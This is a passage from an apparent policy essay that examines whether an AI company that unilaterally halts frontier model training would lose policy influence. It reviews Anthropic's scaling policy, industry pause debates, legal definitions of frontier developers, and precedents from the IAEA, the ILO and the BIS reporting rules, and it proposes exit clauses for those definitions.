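Under the policy, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of the benefits, including its ability to contribute to "AI safety research and policy development". Anthropic thus treats its influence on public policy, as well as its safety research, as something that can justify taking a risk.

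The wording supports the argument less than it first appears to. The analysis covers the benefits, "if any", of advancing the frontier *or* maintaining existing models, so a company that had stopped training but kept its models running could claim some of the same benefits.

An appendix to the policy describes two cases in which Anthropic would still delay. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

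- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

In the second case, Anthropic accepts the risk that a delay will leave it behind, but it won't accept falling behind careless rivals. It had revised the policy four times by July 2026, and the July version still has an appendix on competitors.

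In June Anthropic applied similar reasoning to a pause across the industry. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic conceded a pause by one company would be easier to carry out. But Anthropic thought a single company's pause would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories "at or near the frontier", in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

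This suggests a better version of the argument than the one about existing seats. Suppose governments and companies negotiate a joint pause in 2028. The companies still training need to be at the table because each can offer to stop. A company that stopped in 2026 can no longer offer that. The reply is that the others would still want its promise not to start again, at least while it had the chips and staff to do so. They would then have a reason to include it, though a weaker one each year.

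### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In his view, not building AI at all either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

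Amodei thinks a safe developer can do more good by building, because it can start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice.

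Amodei wrote that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", because a leader can pull the others up with more force. A footnote adds that it also works from behind, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, used this footnote to argue that if a company can run the race to the top from second place, it has less reason to keep pushing the frontier forward.

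Anthropic's own record supports the footnote. In the announcement that came with the February policy, Anthropic reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that the principles behind these frameworks had helped to inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic is describing its own influence here, but the account is plausible, since all three now call for published safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote that first policy about six months before rivals' models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4, so it was behind the leader when it had what may be its largest effect on the law. But it was close behind and training hard. Its record is therefore evidence that a company in second place can influence policy, and only weak evidence that a company that has stopped training can.

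### The case that a halt would add to a company's authority

Some critics think a company would gain influence by stopping. Their best reason is that a warning is more convincing when it is expensive to give. When a company calls AI dangerous while selling it, people may suspect that the warning is a kind of advertising. It would be much harder to suspect this of a company that gave up billions of dollars in future sales.

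*Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History*, a fictional story on an online forum, imagines this happening. It compares the halt to Philip Morris hypothetically ending its expansion and advertising in 1952, when a study found much higher rates of lung cancer among heavy smokers. The author explained in the comments that they wanted to answer people who think a unilateral pause would be foolish, by asking how the world would react to one.

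A story can show only that a reaction is conceivable, not that it is likely. One reader objected that nobody would believe a company that stopped with only a vague statement about its models, and the author found much of this criticism compelling. The objection improves the argument, because a halt would probably add to a company's authority only if the company also published the evidence that led it to stop, such as test results or incident records, in enough detail for others to check.

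*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* discusses Anthropic's claim that it can't pause alone because others are less cautious. The post says the claim sounds plausible but is close to lip service.

The fullest exchange was in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the February policy. He saw no broad political will to slow AI down and worried that overreaching could do harm. One commenter replied that frontier developers help create political will, so they ought to tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Elsewhere in the discussion, Karnofsky wrote that political will had fallen well short of what he had hoped. Another commenter agreed that it was limited, but would have supported a short pause in earlier years, mainly because it would have made later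 pauses more likely.

A company can follow the advice to speak up without halting training, and a leading company may be the best placed to do so. Only the commenter who wanted an early pause was relying on a company actually stopping.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating an international deal. But he has a general pause in mind. If only one company stopped, Beijing would have little reason to take that as a sign of what Washington intends. By contrast, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found a fear among American laboratories and policymakers that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China.

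In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. If Karpf is right, a company that halts might well lose influence, but the public might be no worse off.

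### Do policy roles depend on a definition?

Definitions of a frontier developer mostly don't decide which companies have a policy role. American laws reserve no seats for frontier developers, and companies got most of their other roles by signing a document or being invited. The Frontier Model Forum does define the term and ties membership to it, but it has published no rule for removing a member.

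This argument also gets some support from Anthropic's scaling policy, in which the company plans to promote its recommendations for the industry through "example-setting, addressing unsolved technical problems, advocacy through industry groups, and policy advocacy".

Of these, only the industry groups have members, and anyone can lobby.

Amodei's plan even creates a role for organisations that train no frontier models. He wants independent evaluators working inside each company, and he names METR as an example. One of that week's topics on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* was METR's "monopoly on trust".

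A defender of the argument could say that officials have an unwritten definition of a frontier company and invite the companies that roughly fit it. If so, the definition is very rough, since officials let Nvidia sign the White House accord and left Meta out of the testing agreements announced in May. The premise could also become true later. Amodei wants "frontier AI companies" in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and any body set up to do that would have to decide which companies belong.

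### Does a halted company stop meeting the definitions?

Halting training often doesn't cost a company its policy role. California's test depends on past training, Europe's depends on the models a company has on the market, and the revenue tests depend on sales, so a halt by itself doesn't change whether a company meets them. Lawfare notes that Amodei has cited the $500 million threshold as a protection for smaller companies, but a halted company would have to lose most of its customers before it benefited.

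The relative tests, in the Seoul commitments and at the Forum, do lapse once rivals have moved ahead.

The argument works only if both premises hold under the same definition of "frontier developer", and California and the Forum define the term differently. A halted company can fail the Forum's test and still be a frontier developer under SB 53, which gives it no seat anyway. The argument looks strong only if one takes the roles from one instrument and the loss of status from another. The Forum is the one place where a company might lose both together, and even there the invented company kept its seat after its model stopped being a frontier model.

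A halted company is more at risk of being left out of new policy bodies than of being removed from existing ones. Within about five months in 2026, the American government created new testing agreements, a private framework for reviewing models, an accord and a task force, each with its own group of companies. A halted company can keep every seat it has and still be left out of the next group, and it may have little say in how that group is chosen. Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation, for example, covers a company that "develops" large models, and a company that had stopped would be poorly placed to ask for different wording.

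### What influence would remain?

A company that halts training still knows how to build a model, because it keeps its researchers, its records of past training runs and its existing models. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He is writing about an industry-wide slowdown, but his point also bears on the claim that a company that pauses alone loses its ability to do safety research, since on his account it would have plenty to study for a year or two.

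After that, the company may have little useful left to learn from its existing model. In the same essay, Amodei compares studying 2023 models to make later ones safe to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. If models change as much between 2026 and 2029, a company still studying its 2026 model could learn just as little about how to make the newest ones safe.

A company that halts training keeps its revenue as long as it keeps its customers, and that revenue pays for lawyers, lobbyists and research. The effect on staff is harder to predict, and no company has tested it. Some people who joined to train the largest models would presumably leave. Others might stay because the company had stopped, since Amodei reports that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices.

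It is possible to attract public attention without having a frontier model. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts drew more than 100 million views, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. A guest on ChinaTalk said that the story "broke containment", reaching musicians and Senator Bernie Sanders. Coxon had no company behind him, though people presumably listened because he had helped to train frontier models. They could listen to a company that had halted training for the same reason.

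It is also unclear how much influence a leading company has to lose. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that its models had crossed a dangerous threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. By February it conceded that this had largely failed. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic also said that discussion of safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level".

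The autumn was a better test, because the companies' leaders agreed. After Amodei's September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump then rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The leading companies asked for a slowdown together and didn't get one. They did better on oversight, since the White House accord included outside auditors a few weeks after Amodei proposed outside evaluators.

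The premise that a policy role carries irreplaceable influence therefore looks too strong. By the end of September, being at the frontier had given companies rather little influence over the pace of AI development, the issue a halting company would care about most. It may have given them a good deal of influence over the details of safety law, and a halted company could lose that influence.

### Being consulted less

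When a company loses a seat under a rule, it happens on a specific date, and the company can point to the clause responsible and perhaps dispute it. But officials can start consulting a company less without anyone deciding on it. For example, an official who used to call every month starts to call twice a year because the company has less to tell.

A company that halts training might lose its policy role because officials who worry about the next generation of models want to talk to the people building it, and the Commerce Department's testing centre wants unreleased models. A halted company can offer neither. What it knows about its own model is still true, but fewer people need to know it as rivals' models pull ahead.

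Officials might consult the company about other things, such as what a halt costs, how customers react and how to keep old models secure. The company would also be less open to Karpf's complaint, since it would no longer be winning the race it wanted others to slow. But it would still have an interest in the outcome, because a company that has halted gains if the law makes its rivals halt too. An official who disliked its advice could dismiss it on those grounds.

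Politics could matter more than any of this. The administration that rejected a slowdown in September might consult a halted company less because it disliked the example the company set, however advanced the company's models were. A government that wanted to slow AI down might consult that company before any other.

### What is left of the argument

The argument fails for formal policy roles. No instrument examined here is known to remove a company's seat because it has stopped training, and most don't provide seats. Such a rule could exist only in the Forum's bylaws, which are unpublished.

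A weaker version of the argument still holds. A company that stays stopped while its rivals advance will probably have less influence on AI policy over time, because it has fewer new facts to offer and may be left off new lists. The same is true of a company that keeps training but falls behind. The argument doesn't show how large the loss would be, or whether a well-documented halt would make up for it. Even if the loss were large, the company would have to weigh it against the danger of the models when deciding whether to keep training. Amodei himself says that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop".

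Better evidence would have to come from cases and documents that don't yet exist or aren't public:

- A leading company would have to stop for a year or more. Its meetings with officials, invitations and agreements could then be compared with those from before the halt, and with those of a rival that kept training but fell equally far behind. Only the second comparison separates the effect of halting from the effect of being behind.
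- The Forum would have to publish its bylaws, or decide what to do with a member whose models no longer qualified.
- The Commerce Department would have to explain how it chooses companies for testing agreements, or end one because the company had nothing new to test.
- To show that a halt adds authority, officials would have to act on what the halted company had published, and do so when they had ignored similar warnings from companies still training.

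## How a definition could treat a company that halts

Much of the doubt about Larkfield's position comes from gaps in the texts, most of which have no clear exit rule. Adding a sentence or two could fill each gap.

The best wording depends on what the definition is used for, and a clause that works well in a safety law may work badly in the rules of a membership body. Companies usually want to shed duties, so someone drafting duties has to worry about companies leaving the definition too easily. Companies want to keep seats, so someone drafting membership rules has to worry about companies staying in too easily.

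### Past acts

The simplest clause considers only what a company has done:

> A developer is covered if it has ever trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

A definition could keep covering a company after it stops training, much like SB 53's "has trained" wording. The company then couldn't escape responsibility for a dangerous model by giving up training, but the definition would have the same problem as SB 53 with models the company has sold or deleted. Drafters could fix that by covering anyone who holds such a model, regardless of who trained it.

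The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, grants a privileged status based on a past act. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "has manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon" or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition.

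If one of the five dismantled its last warhead, it would still be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and any amendment would still need its vote. It would also remain exempt from the comprehensive inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that states without nuclear weapons must accept. None of the five has disarmed, so nobody has had to decide whether this result is acceptable.

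The cut-off date shuts out newcomers as well. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons. That suited a treaty meant to stop the group from growing, but it would suit an AI policy body much less. A body that seated every company with a frontier model before 1 January 2026 would keep Larkfield permanently and never admit a younger company that overtook it.

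### A look-back period

A drafter can put a time limit on the past act:

> A developer is covered if, at any time in the last three years, it was training a model meant to use more than 10^26 operations.

If Larkfield was training a successor of that size when it halted on 1 June 2026, it would stop counting as a frontier developer on 1 June 2029. The advantage is that the company, its rivals and the regulator can all work out the date in advance. The words "meant to use" also make clear that an abandoned run counts.

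If this clause were applied to duties, a company could wait out the three years with a dangerous model still on its servers, and the model would be no safer. Duties about a model's security should therefore last as long as the company has the model.

If the clause governs a seat, a company could renew its seat with a token training run. Larkfield's cluster can perform about 10^26 operations in a month, so a month of training every three years would be enough. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year from Larkfield's 3 × 10^26 operations, a 10^26 run would be about 0.5% of their size by early 2029.

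### Ability instead of activity

A definition could depend on what a company is able to do:

> A developer is covered while it controls enough computing power to perform 10^26 training operations in 90 days.

This clause covers a company for as long as it could quickly resume training. Larkfield would stay covered until it had disposed of more than two-thirds of its cluster. It could try to evade the test by selling the chips to an affiliate and renting them back, so the clause would have to count rented chips and chips held by affiliates. But the clause would also cover a cloud company that had never trained a model, and it would miss a company that had sold its chips and kept a dangerous model.

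The IAEA gives some seats on its Board of Governors to the most technically able countries. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces how the agency's members negotiated the rule. Under the 1973 version, the outgoing Board designates the "nine members most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member from each listed region not represented among those nine. The Board now designates the ten most advanced members instead of nine. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects another 22 members to the Board.

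That wording doesn't require a country to be running reactors. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in April 2023, but the IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025) lists it among the 13 designated members for 2025–26. This is the most encouraging precedent for a company that halts, because it suggests that expertise can remain after the activity stops. But Germany still enriches uranium and runs research reactors, so it is more like a company that has ended its large training runs than one that has ended all training.

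In 1982 Spain proposed a stricter rule that would have given designated seats to the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year. Germany would have lost its seat in 2024 under that rule. The proposal failed. In 1988 a working group that had tried allocating seats by six different factors, from population to nuclear research capability, reported "the futility of adopting any single factor".

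The IAEA also ranks members without regard to their conduct. In June 2026 the Board designated members for the coming year, including Russia. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called Russia's continuing violation of another member's sovereignty unacceptable, but acknowledged that the decision rested on the technology rule. By the same logic, a company couldn't keep a seat awarded for technical rank on the grounds that it had halted for responsible reasons.

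### One threshold to enter, another to leave

A single threshold can make a company's status flicker, as it did in California for the company whose revenue dipped to $400 million for a year. A second threshold would prevent this:

> A developer becomes large when its annual revenue passes $500 million. It stops being large after two years in a row below $300 million.

That company would be classed as large throughout, so it wouldn't have to disband its compliance team and then rebuild it. A company could try to escape the classification by pushing its revenue below the lower figure, for example by deferring sales, but it would have to keep its revenue there for two years.

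The same approach would give a halted company more time at the Frontier Model Forum. A company would still have to pass the twelve-month rule to join, but it would fail the membership test only once a better model had been in wide use for three years. Larkfield would then fail on 1 March 2029 instead of 1 March 2027. In the EU, the Commission could keep its entry rules, and legislators could extend the right to request reassessment to models classified by compute.

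A gap between the entry and exit thresholds for seats favors current members. If members write their own rules, they can set the exit threshold so low that none of them ever loses a seat.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) uses a decision, not a numerical threshold, to determine when a country loses special status. Its constitution gives ten of the 28 government places on its Governing Body to "Members of chief industrial importance". The Governing Body must determine which countries those are "as occasion requires", after an impartial committee has considered the question. *Composition of committees and other bodies for 2024–2027*, from the ILO's training centre (ITCILO), marks Brazil, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United States as holding the status.

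A country whose industry declines keeps its reserved place at least until the Governing Body decides to reconsider it, which might never happen. If the country loses the place, its government can still compete for one of the other 18. The reserved share was once much larger. The 1919 text, in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation*, reserved eight of the 12 government places.

An AI body could copy both features by using a committee that isn't made up of the company's rivals and by opening some seats to companies that no longer qualify for a reserved one.

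### A declared halt

None of these clauses distinguishes a company that has stopped on purpose from one that is merely between projects. A separate status would:

> A developer that has stopped training frontier models may declare a halt. Each quarter it confirms that neither it nor its affiliates have resumed, and reports who controls its models and chips. It gives 30 days' notice before it restarts.

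The law could then drop duties that make no sense for such a company, such as planning for models it won't build, and keep the duties that protect its existing models. A public register of declared halts would also help with the problem of new policy bodies, since officials could use it to find halted companies when drawing up an invitation list.

The US Commerce Department came fairly close to this in September 2024. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out its proposed rule, which would have implemented part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110. American companies and individuals would have notified the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter if they were doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

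- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second

A cluster that size would contain about 320,000 A100 chips and could reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days at its rated speed. After each notification, BIS would have sent questions about security, ownership of model parameters and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

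Under the rule, a company that halted training would have had to email BIS an "affirmation of no applicable activities" for each of the seven quarters after the one covered by its last notification. It could then have stopped emailing until it had something to report. Had the rule been in force, Larkfield would have reported its abandoned run by 15 July 2026 and sent its seventh and last affirmation on 15 April 2028.

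The rule had some odd gaps in how it would track a halted company. BIS would have sent questions only after a company notified it of activity, so a company that only affirmed it had nothing to report would have received none about the models it still held. The explanatory text was broader, describing the seven reports as confirming that nothing in the company's last report had changed. Under the operative text, acquiring a large cluster was a reportable activity but owning one wasn't, so Larkfield could have kept all its chips and still dropped out of the reporting system. Because the threshold applied to a single training run, a company could also have kept improving an old model in smaller runs while truthfully affirming that it had nothing to report.

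In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, which addresses the reporting requirements, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended fuller quarterly reports on safety practices and a registry of large concentrations of chips. A registry would help verify a declared halt, since a regulator would at least know which machines to ask about.

The rule never took effect. AGORA's entry under the same title (2024) lists it as not enacted or finalised, and the order it was meant to implement is no longer in force.

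Companies could abuse a definition that relies on declared halts by declaring one whenever it is convenient. If a pause as short as OpenAI's in the autumn brought lighter duties, every developer could claim them between training runs. The law could withhold any relief until a company had been stopped for two full quarters and treat a false confirmation as a serious breach, but someone would still need to be able to check that training had stopped.

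### Observer membership

A membership body could move a halted company to a lesser seat instead of removing it:

> A member that stops training becomes an observer for up to three years. It attends meetings, may speak and receives safety information, but does not vote.

A company that halted training but still served customers would go on receiving warnings about new jailbreaks. Its rivals would no longer have to share control with it.

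The IAEA tried something similar in 1961, when its General Conference had again failed to elect an African country to the Board. Britain proposed inviting two African states to take part in the Board with every right except the vote. A few Board members objected to "second-class membership", but nobody voted against the idea, and Ghana and Tunisia became observers the following year. Observer status was an improvement for countries that had no seat, but it would be a demotion for a company that used to vote.

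If competitors decide who has "stopped training", they may be tempted to use the rule to silence a member that has criticised them. An impartial committee like the ILO's would reduce that risk. An observer might also free ride by collecting its rivals' warnings and contributing none, so its access should depend on sharing what it learns from its own models.

### Would these clauses protect the wrong companies?

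Several of these options would let companies without current models keep their seats. Where places are limited, a halted company could take one that an active developer needs. Even where they aren't, a larger body is harder to run. In the 1980s the United States warned that expanding the IAEA Board to 44 members would make consensus harder and raise costs. But a halted company that still runs a model has useful information for a body concerned with security or misuse, at least for a few years, so a seat or observer place with an end date seems reasonable.

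Entrenchment is a much better objection, and most of the evidence for it comes from the IAEA. As early as 1969, the United States described the designated seats as having "11 de facto permanent members". Twelve of the 13 countries designated for 2025–26 had also held designated seats the year before, according to the IAEA's 2024 notice; the Netherlands had replaced Belgium. When China joined in 1984, the members created an extra seat so that no country had to leave. Iran has complained since 2015 of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

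The original statute did contain one safeguard, which barred countries designated as producers of nuclear raw materials or suppliers of technical assistance from holding the same kind of seat two years running. The 1973 amendment abolished that category. Later reform has been slow. Mayhew reports that by 2025, an expansion adopted in 1999 had 68 of the 120 acceptances it needed. An exit rule is therefore best written at the start, before any members have a reason to block it.

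Even a good exit rule doesn't fully answer the objection. A clause that protects a company that stopped training out of caution also protects one that ran out of ideas, because the second company can always declare a halt and describe its failure as caution. Regulators could ask for the safety evidence behind the decision, but a company with weak models could probably write a plausible case. An expiry date would limit how long such a company is protected, but wouldn't keep it from being protected at all.

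The cost of supervising inactive firms is less of a worry. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024, and that its survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. That estimate doesn't include the regulator's time, but reading a quarterly email from a firm that has halted is little work. Inspecting the firm's security would cost much more. The expense is justified while the firm holds a model worth stealing, and a regulator could sensibly stop inspecting once the firm had shown that it had deleted its models and disposed of its chips.
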